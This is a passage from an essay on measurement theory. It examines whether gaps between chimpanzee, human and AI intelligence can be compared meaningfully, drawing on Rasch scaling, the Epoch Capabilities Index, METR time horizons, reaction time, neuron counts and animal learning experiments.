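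Luce and Tukey proved that if a system passes double cancellation and meets versions of the solvability and Archimedean conditions, both factors have interval scales with a common unit. The Rasch model passes double cancellation automatically, because its log-odds are ability minus difficulty. (The table above comes from the model, with abilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.5 and difficulties of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.) Richard Perline, Benjamin Wright and Howard Wainer concluded in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (1979) that where the model holds, its scores are interval measurements.

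On this account, the gap claim has a definite meaning in terms of answers to questions, and nobody has to judge how far apart two minds look. If humans do exactly as well on one question as chimpanzees do on an easier one, the difference in difficulty between the two questions equals the lower gap. Given any two other questions separated by the same difference, the upper gap is larger if the superintelligence does better on the harder one than humans do on the easier one.

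The argument's weak point is the condition "where the model holds". In *The Rasch Model from the Perspective of the Representational Theory of Measurement* (2008), Andrew Kyngdon rejected the argument, and Denny Borsboom and Annemarie Zand Scholten replied the same year in *The Rasch Model and Conjoint Measurement Theory from the Perspective of Psychometrics*. Conjoint measurement starts from an observed order, but a tester observes only right and wrong answers, usually one per person per question. The percentages in a table like the one above are estimates. If the tester gets them by fitting the Rasch model, they will pass double cancellation whatever the students wrote, because the model cannot produce a table that fails.

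A real test therefore has to use the raw success rates of groups, since one person seldom answers the same question often enough. Testers can group people by total score and treat each group as one row of the table, although the people in a group still differ in ability. Each cell needs more than 2,000 answers to distinguish a true rate of 62 percent from one of 65. With ten groups and twenty questions, there are 136,800 ways to pick three rows and three columns, so some of these smaller tables will fail by chance even if the model is exactly right. Passing is not conclusive either, because Michell's evidence that ordered stages can fit the Rasch model applies here too.

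Still, double cancellation does test structure, and raw answers can fail it badly. If data for chimpanzees, humans and machines passed it, a defender of the gap claim would have much better evidence than a scale drawn by intuition.

### The same answers on another scale

Frederic Lord, the author of the story about football numbers, raised a different objection in *The "Ability" Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1975). It applies even if the Rasch model fits perfectly. Replace every ability θ with ξ = e^θ and every difficulty b with δ = e^b. The formula becomes

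P = ξ / (ξ + δ).

This leaves every person's chance of answering each question correctly unchanged, so no number of answers could be evidence for one version over the other.

Suppose a chimpanzee, a human and a machine have abilities of 0, 3 and 5. The lower gap is 3 and the upper gap is 2, so the gap claim is false. On the other scale, their abilities are about 1, 20 and 148. The lower gap is about 19 and the upper gap about 128, so the claim is true. For a question with a difficulty of 0 on the original scale, the predicted success rates are 50, 95 and 99.3 percent on both scales.

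Lord's point applies to any strictly increasing function of θ, not only exponentials, provided that the tester changes the formula to match. The Rasch model thus gives an interval scale only when combined with a decision to write the formula in terms of ability minus difficulty, just as the Elo formula uses the difference between two players' ratings.

Wright concedes that anyone can turn an interval scale into a ratio scale by choosing an origin and exponentiating, and concludes that the distinction between the two types has no mathematical importance. This is true as long as the user remembers that equal differences in θ become equal ratios in ξ. Someone who subtracts on both scales can get opposite answers, as the example shows, and Wright doesn't say here which scale to subtract on.

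Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that the same increase in difficulty cancels a given lead in ability anywhere on the scale, and that only differences in θ match these increases. If "gap" means the extra difficulty a mind can handle, then subtracting values of θ is the right way to measure it. The choice is like the one between subtracting chess ratings and subtracting strengths, where evidence from win rates favoured ratings.

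Under that definition, the gap claim is about log-odds on a set of questions. Many people who make the claim mean something else, such as what a mind could invent or control, and equal steps in log-odds need not be equal steps in that. Lord's rescaling shows that we can't tell from the answers alone whether they are.

### From toddlers to adults

The closest we can come to putting chimpanzees and adult humans on one scale of this kind is to link them through children's test scores. The fifth edition of the Stanford–Binet, the American test that descends from Binet's scale through Terman's, reports "change-sensitive scores", which its makers derived from the Rasch model. Unlike IQs, these scores run on one scale from age two to adulthood, so they record growth. The link between chimpanzees and children comes from a study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), cited by Read and colleagues,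 which compared chimpanzees with German toddlers. The two groups did about equally well on physical tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that chimpanzees are at the same level as the toddlers, at 0 on the θ scale, and the average adult is at 8. A machine would then need an ability above 16 to make the gap claim true. On a question that the average adult gets right half the time, such a machine would fail less than once in 2,900 attempts.

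Rescaling the same abilities changes the standard completely:

| Scale | Chimpanzee | Average adult | What the gap claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 | 8 | A machine with θ above 16 |
| e^θ | 1 | 2,981 | A machine with θ above about 8.7 |
| −e^(−θ) | −1 | −0.0003 | No machine could satisfy it |

On the middle scale, a machine needs only twice the average adult's odds of success on each question. It would then solve two-thirds of the questions on which an average adult has an even chance, as many people can. If the gap claim were true on this scale, the gap between bright and average adults would also exceed the gap between average adults and chimpanzees. The last scale is based on the odds of failure, so scores can never reach 0, and the average adult is already so close to 0 that no improvement could match the distance from chimpanzee to adult. All three scales keep the same order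 and fit the same answers. The result barely depends on the figure of 8, because the claim is impossible on the last scale whenever adults have at least twice the toddlers' odds of success.

Before anyone gets to this choice, the chain itself needs several assumptions:

- Chimpanzees match toddlers in whatever the Stanford–Binet measures. That match held only for the physical tasks, and on working memory Read and colleagues put chimpanzees level with older children. If five-year-olds were at 4 on the scale, the machine would need an ability above 12 instead of 16.
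- The tasks for chimpanzees belong on the same scale as the test questions. Most of those questions depend on language, so a chimpanzee would fail them for reasons that have little to do with their difficulty for a child.
- Ability at two and ability at thirty are amounts of the same thing. No toddler answers the questions that separate adults, so test makers link the ages through children in between, who share some questions with their neighbours. Errors in these links add up, like errors in a chain of chess players.
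- The Rasch model holds at every age, so that the steps in one part of the scale equal the steps in another.
- Machines fit the model as well as people do. If their successes do not follow the order of difficulty for humans, their ability has no single value on the scale.

The upper gap would also need questions that people cannot answer. The average adult would correctly answer a question with a difficulty of 16 on this scale about once in 2,980 attempts, so testers would struggle to measure its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in *Artificiality's First Exam*, arguing that a method that infers difficulty from a population's performance cannot estimate the difficulty of a question nobody has solved yet. Testers could use weaker machines to link the range between people and the superintelligence, but each link would depend on the last assumption in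 the list.

The chain supports only the modest conclusion that test makers can express a child's development as a numerical length on a Rasch scale, and that a chimpanzee's level probably lies in the early part of that length, at a point that varies with the task. It provides no measurements for the upper half of the comparison.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Machines have a latent-trait scale of their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single number based on its scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. In June 2026 the index combined 41 of them. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted a scale that would cover long periods, because developers soon produce models that get nearly everything right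 on any one benchmark. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped Rasch curve, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

If every benchmark had the same slope, this would be the Rasch model with whole benchmarks in place of questions. With different slopes, the argument from conjoint measurement fails. For example, suppose two benchmarks have a difficulty of 0 and slopes of ½ and 2. A model with a capability of −1 scores 38 percent on the first and 12 percent on the second, so the second is harder for it. A model with a capability of 1 scores 62 and 88 percent, so the first is harder for it. A table of such scores cannot be additive, because the benchmarks don't have the same order of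 difficulty for every model.

Ho and colleagues say that their scale leaves two choices open, the zero and the unit. They fix both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar model to build a price index for AI services, also says that its scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. An interval scale leaves only these two choices open, but these scales do so only if the S-shaped curve in the formula is fixed. Lord's rescaling adds a third choice, because a slightly different formula with e^C and e^D in place of C and D predicts every benchmark score equally well.

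The effect appears in a comparison of the same form as the gap claim. Many people found the step between OpenAI's language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 less impressive than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ho and colleagues point out that the fitted capabilities imply the opposite. The table gives their figures and two rescaled versions.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
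| Capability, C | 1.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Odds of success, e^C | 2.746 | 5.053 | 13.599 | 2.307 | 8.546 |
| Odds of failure with a minus sign, −e^(−C) | −0.364 | −0.198 | −0.074 | 0.166 | 0.124 |

The last two rows give the odds that the formula predicts for a WinoGrande question. The upper gap is 1.6 times the lower gap when measured in capability, 3.7 times when measured in odds of success, and only three-quarters when measured in odds of failure. Ho and colleagues suggest that people were less impressed by GPT-5 because so many notable models came out between it and GPT-4, or that their own estimates for early models are unreliable because the data are sparse. Both may be true, but people who judged progress by how many of GPT-3's mistakes had disappeared could also have been right, by that measure, to be less impressed.

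Ho and colleagues tested the shape of the curve by replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, then comparing how well each version predicted held-back scores. The straight line explained 86.8 percent of the variation and the S-shaped curve 86.4 percent, with 253 parameters each. These results don't settle which shape is right, yet the spacing depends on the shape, as it did in Michell's example of three people who answer one question.

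Using many benchmarks reduces this problem. Two models that look close together at the top of an easy benchmark may be far apart on a harder one, and the fit uses both results. The long-run trend is therefore much steadier than any single comparison. When Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks and refitted the scale 100 times, the yearly rise at the frontier was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95 percent of cases, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis. This shows that the choice of benchmarks matters little if they all follow the same kind of curve, but every refit assumed that curve, so the test can't show that it is the right one.

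The choice of benchmarks also affects the spacing, independently of the models. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any answer. They also warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly all models score close to zero. The scale is least reliable at the top, where a superintelligence would be.

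### Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

Epoch's best-known finding from the index compares differences at two parts of the scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the highest score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, about 1.85 times as fast (90 percent interval 1.3 to 3.1). Epoch analysed 17 models that held the record when they came out, drawn from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Two straight lines joined at a bend fit these points better than one line did, but Epoch did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve.

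The claim that progress sped up assumes that a point gained at the upper end of the scale counts for as much as one gained lower down. Epoch AI calls its index's scale linear and says that "in theory" a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a jump from 140 to 150. It also says that absolute values and slopes are meaningless on their own, but that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. These are properties of an interval scale. Their theoretical basis is the S-shaped curve, on which a 10-point jump multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever it starts. Based on the 2025 figures, that factor would be about 1.5 on WinoGrande.

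A mild, smooth change in spacing would make the acceleration disappear. By Epoch's fitted lines, the record rose from about 108 to 127 before the bend in April 2024 and to about 153 after it. If each point counted for a little under 3 percent less than the point below it, so that the value of a point halved every 25 points, the average yearly gain would be the same before and after the bend. This is the same kind of change as in the last row of the table of GPT models. The benchmark scores don't rule it out, because the formula changes to match.

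*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the index and compares it to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the intervals of both. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, its author grants that models tend to improve on all benchmarks together, so the index is a reasonable guide to which model will do better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* likewise treats a score on a single benchmark as ordinal.

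Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives other evidence of acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures and compared how well each trend predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on the index, on a separate mathematics index and on the logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete. On the fourth measure, an index based on unusual programming problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. The mathematics and WeirdML indices use the same S-shaped curve, so the curve does not always produce an acceleration. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the change, and the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted.

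The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raises another doubt about this agreement. Benchmarks partly reflect the models that people build, so a shared flaw in measurement may explain the speed-up on both the index and the length of tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence if the same choices shaped both measures.

In a later analysis, using data from September 2026, Epoch AI reports that the record has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and by 6 points a year among earlier kinds. The reasoning models' records run from 136.6 to 162.5 and the others' from 126.2 to 137.6, so the two ranges share only about one point of the scale. Comparing the two rates therefore assumes that a point represents the same increase in ability in both ranges, which nobody has checked.

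By contrast, comparing the dates when models reached a given score requires only that the scale put the models in the right order. The first reasoning model on Epoch's list reached 136.6 in September 2024, and non-reasoning models did not pass that score until February 2025. Apart from errors in the scores, reasoning models were therefore about five months ahead at that point on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. If both series had covered the same long range of scores, the time each took would show which improved faster, without assuming equal intervals. Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so its data contain no such range.

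Researchers already use gaps on the index as units. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far the models in academic papers trail the best available ones, uses a 12-point gap as a threshold in one of its measures, wherever on the scale the gap occurs. Its main results depend less on the index's scale, because two of them kept the same sign when it switched to another index. Globaia reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, includes a benchmark trend on Anthropic's version of the index in a November 2026 assessment of whether research at Anthropic has accelerated. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory and asks researchers to state and justify the type of scale they use. Epoch has done more of this than most, since it states what its scale assumes.

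The gap claim requires humans and chimpanzees on the index as well as machines. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* describes an attempt to add people. Most humans score almost perfectly on tests of abstract reasoning with pictures and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single score per test-taker cannot reproduce both patterns, so the project switched to four scores, one for each of four skills. This gives four gaps between a human and a machine, and combining them into one requires choosing weights again. Chimpanzees cannot take any of these benchmarks, so the index cannot measure the lower gap.

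## Measures with a natural zero, such as time, trials and neurons

Researchers can time how quickly a chimpanzee presses a button when a light comes on, count the trials it needs to learn which of three objects hides food, and count the neurons in its brain, even though it cannot take an AI benchmark. Seconds, trials and neurons all have ratio scales, and a reaction time does not depend on who else takes the test. Some of these measures also apply to people and machines, so they could give C, H and S numbers with fixed relative spacing. But the gaps between those numbers would be in seconds, trials or neurons, while the gap claim is about intelligence.

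### The search for a zero of intelligence

IQ has no natural zero, though some early testers hoped to find one for intelligence. In the LessWrong exchange that discussed chess ratings, a commenter calculated that someone four standard deviations above average is 60 percent better than the median person, because an IQ of 160 is 60 percent more than 100. This assumes that an IQ of 0 means no intelligence. If an IQ of 40 meant no intelligence, the same person would be twice as intelligent as the median person, and if an IQ of 90 did, seven times as intelligent.

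In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1926), Edward Thorndike and his colleagues tried to locate the zero by finding tasks so easy that the faintest trace of intellect would be enough to do them. They relied on expert judges to rank the tasks by difficulty. This puts the zero wherever the judges think intellect begins. A judge who counts a flatworm's reflexes as intellect will put the zero lower than one who doesn't.

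Thurstone used children's test scores instead, in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928). When he placed children of different ages on one scale, older children had both a higher average and a wider spread. Suppose four-year-olds average 140 with a spread of 4, eight-year-olds average 170 with a spread of 7, and twelve-year-olds average 190 with a spread of 9. The spread falls by 1 for every 10-point fall in the average, so it would reach zero at an average of 100. Thurstone treated the point where the spread vanishes as zero ability, because people with no ability can't differ in it. In the example, twelve-year-olds would then average 90 units of ability, 2.25 times the four-year-olds' 40. In his own data, the zero fell near the time of birth.

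A group with no ability would show no differences, but a lack of differences doesn't show that a group has no ability. People hardly vary in their number of fingers, for example, yet they have ten. Thurstone also got the spacing of his scale by assuming that ability follows a normal curve at each age, so his zero depends on that assumption. Even a correct zero would help only with claims like Son's "10,000 times smarter", because the zero cancels when we compare differences.

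### Indicators and abilities

A 20-centimetre column of mercury is twice as long as a 10-centimetre one, but the mercury is not twice as hot. The column's length has a ratio scale, but it indicates temperature, a different quantity, and physicists had to learn what curve connects the two. A seismometer's trace also has a length in millimetres, and Richter had to decide that a trace ten times as large should add one unit to an earthquake's magnitude.

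Let a be a mind's ability and y its score on some indicator, with

y = f(a).

If we know only that f is increasing, even perfect knowledge of the indicator y tells us only the order of the abilities. Although y has a ratio scale, ability has only an ordinal scale until we learn more about f.

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler compared people near the two ends of a group of a thousand on traits with a true zero, such as height, running speed and memory span. The ratio between them seldom exceeded three to one, which seems to support Yudkowsky's picture. But AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, cites much larger ratios in *The range of human intelligence*. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics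 contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100.

Both sets of ratios can be right about the same people. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that output such as published papers depends on several traits multiplied together, each with a modest range. Suppose there are five traits, and on each the best person in a thousand has 2.5 times as much as the worst. If people rank in the same order on all five, the best person's output is about 98 times the worst's. If the traits are independent and their logarithms follow normal curves, it is about 8 times the worst's.

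We can therefore describe the human range as 2.5 to 1, 8 to 1 or 98 to 1, depending on which quantity we call intelligence. The Putnam scores would make it infinite, since the ratio is 100 to 0. But the students who scored 0 were good enough at mathematics to enter, so their score doesn't mean they had no mathematical ability.

### Reaction time, memory span and neurons

In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), the American psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that reaction time, unlike IQ, has a true zero and standard units, so researchers can use it to compare a child with an adult, or one generation with the next, without a norm group. In his best-known procedure, a person rests a finger on a button until one of several lights comes on, then moves to press the button beside that light.

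Reaction time is related to intelligence. Ian Deary and colleagues (2001) tested 900 Scots aged about 56 and found that people with higher scores on a mental test reacted faster. The correlation was −0.31 when there was one possible signal and −0.49 when there were four. Squaring these figures shows that reaction time accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in test scores in the first case and a quarter in the second.

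The relation between reaction time and intelligence also does not hold outside the human range. A photocell wired to a switch reacts thousands of times faster than any person and has no intelligence. A defender of reaction time can reasonably limit the relation to minds that work like ours, but that excludes the machines that the gap claim is about.

Memory span has the same problem. Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees hold about two items in working memory and human adults about seven, so the lower gap is five items and a machine that held more than twelve would satisfy the gap claim. Even a cheap phone holds billions. People can also pass twelve with practice. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student whose span for digits rose from 7 to 79 after about 230 hours of training. He was a keen runner and had learned to code groups of digits as running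 times. His span for letters stayed at about six. His digit span had grown by 72 items, more than 14 times the gap between chimpanzees and people, but nobody would say that his intelligence had grown that much.

Neurons might seem a better measure, since they are part of what produces thought. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample of them. She estimates that the human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons and the chimpanzee's roughly 6 billion, so the lower gap is about 10 billion. A brain with more than 26 billion cortical neurons would satisfy the gap claim, and the long-finned pilot whale already has one, with about 37 billion according to a microscope count by Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014).

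The pilot whale has 21 billion more cortical neurons than humans, about twice the difference between humans and chimpanzees. As a ratio, its lead over humans is slightly smaller than humans' lead over chimpanzees, at 2.3 times compared with 2.7 times. Hardly anyone concludes from either result that pilot whales are superintelligent. It may well be true that a neuron in a whale's cortex does less than one in ours, or that whales use theirs for other things, but anyone who makes this argument is correcting the count by some other idea of intelligence.

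### Learning to pick the odd one out

Counting the trials an animal needs to learn a task comes closer to measuring intelligence, because learning is part of what most people mean by the word. The LessWrong exchange includes an example from a 1960s experiment on the oddity problem. In the simplest version, an animal sees three objects, two of them identical, and finds food under the third. In a harder version, the matching objects share only one property. Thomas (2019), in *Oddity*, describes a set of five objects that differ in size and shape, where four have the same colour and the animal must choose the fifth.

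According to the commenter, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. We can use the figures for chimpanzees, children and the best humans to make a comparison of the same form as the gap claim. Every row of the table uses these three figures.

| Measure | Chimpanzees | Children | Best humans | Lower gap | Upper gap | Upper ÷ lower |
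|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,310 | 760 | 138 | 550 | 622 | 1.1 |
| Logarithm of trials (base 10) | 3.117 | 2.881 | 2.140 | 0.236 | 0.741 | 3.1 |
| Tasks learned per 10,000 trials | 7.63 | 13.16 | 72.46 | 5.5 | 59.3 | 10.7 |
| Square of trials, in thousands | 1,716.1 | 577.6 | 19.0 | 1,138.5 | 558.6 | 0.5 |

Measured in trials, the gap between children and the best humans is about the same as the gap between chimpanzees and children. Measured in learning rate, which is one divided by the number of trials, the upper gap is 11 times the lower. Both measures have a natural zero, and neither is a distortion of the other. An advantage of the logarithmic row is that its gaps are the same size whether they are calculated from trials or from rates. The square of the trials, in the last row, would be an odd choice of measure, but it keeps the animals and people in the same order, and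 if ability followed it, the upper gap would be half the lower.

The commenter had compared people with monkeys and concluded that the two gaps were of similar size. Measured in trials, the gap from monkeys to children is 710, slightly larger than the 622 from children to the best humans. Measured in the logarithm of trials, the second gap is 2.6 times the first. So when monkeys are the lowest group, which gap is larger depends on whether we use trials or their logarithm.

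The numbers probably come from a 1968 study by Strong, Drash and Hedges, described in Thomas and Frost's *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (1983). Subjects had to choose correctly 90 percent of the time in two consecutive sessions of 30 trials. Only those who had worked on oddity problems before met this standard, so the trial count leaves out whatever they had already learned. In a similar 1961 experiment by Irwin Bernstein, the standard was 90 percent in a single session of 20 or 30 trials. His apes needed 530 to 640 trials and his monkeys 940 to 2,060. Compared with the 760 trials for children, these figures would suggest that apes learn faster than children. Thomas and Frost warn that the two experiments differ too much for close comparison, and their warning also applies to any single figure for "the chimpanzee".

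The passing standard also limits how well anyone can do. If the count includes the two sessions of 30, a learner that understood the task at once would still need 60 trials. Suppose C is chimpanzees, H is the best humans and S is this perfect learner. Measured in trials, the upper gap is 78 and the lower gap is 1,172, so the gap claim is false. Measured in learning rate, the upper gap is nearly one and a half times the lower, so the claim is true.

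Small changes in the objects also alter the number of trials needed. Thomas and Frost trained four squirrel monkeys on ten practice problems, two of which used cylinders that differed only in size. The monkeys needed 13 trials on average when the difference was large and 109 when it was small. The harder problem took about eight times as many trials even though the monkeys practised it later, when they had more experience.

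Some animals fail to learn a task before the experiment ends. Thomas and Frost report that the cats and raccoons in Strong and Hedges's *Comparative studies in simple oddity learning* (1966) still performed no better than chance after 4,800 trials. The animals' learning rate might be zero, or they might have succeeded on trial 5,000. Thomas and Frost suspect that the design was at fault, because the experiment used only nine objects and the same object could be right on one trial and wrong on the next.

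Thomas describes a similar case with a related test. An animal chooses between two new objects, one of which hides food, and gets six tries before the objects change. The score is how often it is right on the second try. J. M. Warren suggested in 1965 that this might be a good way to compare the learning ability of species. His graph showed rhesus monkeys choosing correctly 85 percent of the time after 400 problems, and rats 55 percent after 1,800. By 1974 he had concluded that the test reflected eyesight more than learning, since nearly all the problems were visual and rats see poorly. Two decades later, Bailey and Thomas gave rats a related problem with scented ping-pong balls. Between the 16th and 30th problems, four rats averaged 87 percent on the second try. That compares well with a chimpanzee's record on the visual version.

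Eighteen hundred problems and thirty problems are both exact counts with a true zero. They differ because the number depends on the animal's senses as well as its ability to learn, and the counts don't separate the two. The psychologist Hayes (1962) regretted that there was no single set of operations for measuring the intelligence of different species. He hoped somebody would eventually find one that allowed the same kind of comparison between a rat and a monkey as between people at the two ends of the human range, which is close to what the gap claim needs.

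### Years of work to close a gap

Salamon's idea of design effort suggests timing the engineers who build a mind rather than the mind itself. AI Impacts distinguishes a system's performance from the difficulty of building a machine that performs as well. It has no formal unit for this difficulty, but compares how long AI took to go from weak human play to the best human play.

In Scott Alexander's version of Yudkowsky's line, an AI went from the level of an average person to Einstein's in a day. In board games, crossing the human range took decades. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, the level of a world champion. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the range between beginners and top professionals. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and in 1994 the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player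 ever. Progress was faster on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where programs took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best, but AI Impacts guesses that the whole human range would have taken at least a decade.

Later evidence is more mixed. Go programs overtook the best professionals in 2016 and 2017. In 2020, AI Impacts reported that photo-labelling programs took more than 14 years to match an untrained person but only about three more to match a trained one. That pattern fits Yudkowsky's picture better. AI Impacts had warned that its earlier examples, mostly board games, might not be typical.

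Even a complete list of such times would give only the width of the human range. It would leave out the lower gap, because chimpanzees don't play chess and nobody can say when a chess program passed them. The number of years also depends on how much money people spent and how fast computers were improving. Suppose that chess ratings rose steadily over the forty years, while computers of the same price doubled in speed every two years. The lower and upper halves of the climb would each take twenty years. But each half would multiply the computing power required by about a thousand, so by subtraction the increase in the upper half would be about a thousand times the increase in the lower half.

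AI Impacts also disputes Yudkowsky's inference from the similarity of human brains. You can often make a machine worse by breaking a random piece, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece will improve it. People differ in intelligence partly because each generation carries new harmful mutations, and these differences would exist whether it was easy or hard to build a better brain. A dead person's brain has much the same structure as a living one, but an engineer who had built the equivalent of a dead brain would still be far from building a living one.

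In an unfinished note, AI Impacts raises a further complication for the upper gap. If machines start to do the research themselves, the pace of earlier progress is a poor guide to how long the next stretch will take. A gap that human engineers could cross in fifty years might take machines one year. Measured in years, the gap would have shrunk, although the two minds at its ends were the same.

### The length of tasks that AI systems complete

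The best-known measure of AI progress in units of time comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. METR estimates this by fitting an S-shaped curve to the system's successes and failures, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis.

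*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the two Claude models is 260 minutes, 4.6 times the 56.5-minute gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured in doublings, however, the gap between the Claude models is smaller, at 2.4 against 4.1. Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that cut the values of recent models by up to 20 percent. Reducing Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 percent, to 256 minutes, does not change which gap is larger on either measure.

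METR's trend lines use doublings, and its formula gives a reason to prefer them. Write h for a system's horizon and t for the length of a task. The formula is then

log-odds of success = β(log h − log t).

METR fits a separate β for each system. If β were the same for every system, this would be the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of a task, and doubling the horizon would multiply the odds of success on every task by the same factor. With separate values of β, two systems can both have a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes while their 80 percent horizons are 23 and 9 minutes, so the gap between them depends on the success rate at which it is measured.

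The formula also does not show that each doubling is an equal increase in ability. Suppose that a task consists of one-minute steps, that a system has the same chance of failing at each, and that one failure ruins the task. To raise its horizon from one minute to two, the system must cut its failure rate per step from 50 percent to about 29 percent. To raise it from 60 minutes to 120, it must cut the rate from about 1.15 percent to 0.58 percent. Someone who measures skill by the error rate could call the first doubling 36 times as large as the second. Someone who thinks that long tasks require planning, which short ones hardly test, might instead call the later doublings larger.

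The same uncertainty affects the claim that progress has accelerated. METR (January 2026) put the doubling time for task length at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates show slower growth than the 89-day figure. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gave 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon. As with points on Epoch's index, faster growth in task length shows that ability itself has accelerated only if a step at one end of the scale reflects the same gain in ability as a step at the other.

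METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours". Subtracting one such lower limit from another doesn't give the gap between two models, and the same problem arises with chess players who win every game. METR could add longer tasks, but it would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

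The horizon also has no clear value for humans or chimpanzees, the other two minds in the gap claim. It is measured in human working time, and a person who notices and repairs mistakes may have no task length at which success falls to one half. Chimpanzees cannot do any of METR's tasks, so their horizon is presumably zero. If we gave humans a finite horizon H and measured the gaps in minutes, the claim would be true whenever a machine's horizon exceeded 2H. If we measured them in doublings, it would be false for every machine with a finite horizon, because doubling zero always gives zero.

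## Logarithmic scales of rarity among people and of complexity

METR counts task length in doublings, which puts AI systems on a logarithmic scale. Two recent proposals also use logarithms, and are meant to measure the difficulty of many kinds of questions on a ratio scale. One is based on how few people can answer a question, and the other on the number of bits in the shortest hint that lets a small language model answer it. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge, worked on both. If either proposal does give a ratio scale, anyone with values for C, H and S could settle the gap claim by subtraction.

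### Levels of rarity

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set the level of a question at

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer has level 0, and a question that one person in a thousand can answer has level 3. With B = 2 the levels are in bits, so a question that one person in eight can answer has 3 bits. Changing the base multiplies every level by the same number, as a change of unit does on a ratio scale.

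Nobody can test everyone alive, so the researchers estimated p. They collected questions without pictures from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the public ICAR reasoning tests. For each question, they told a language model who had taken the test and what share had answered correctly, then asked it to estimate what share of the world would do so, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

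As a check on the method, five language models predicted the result of a whole sample from the result of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR the predictions were wrong by 3 or 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own success rates were wrong by about 7. On TIMSS the models were wrong by 12 to 16 points and the subgroups' own rates by 13, so the models hardly helped. Accuracy also depended on the country. The predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western countries that included England and the United States, but at only about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. This is a serious weakness because the scale is supposed to represent the whole world.

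The estimates were still useful for checking the scales of a rubric. Another language model had used the rubric to rate the same questions from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand. The rubric's designers assumed that each step up makes success ten times rarer, but Romero and colleagues found that the factor per step varied widely. It was about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task, 5 for knowledge, 1.6 for comprehension and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. One step of volume is therefore worth 5 bits and one step of spatial reasoning a third of a bit, a 15-fold difference between steps that look equal in the rubric.

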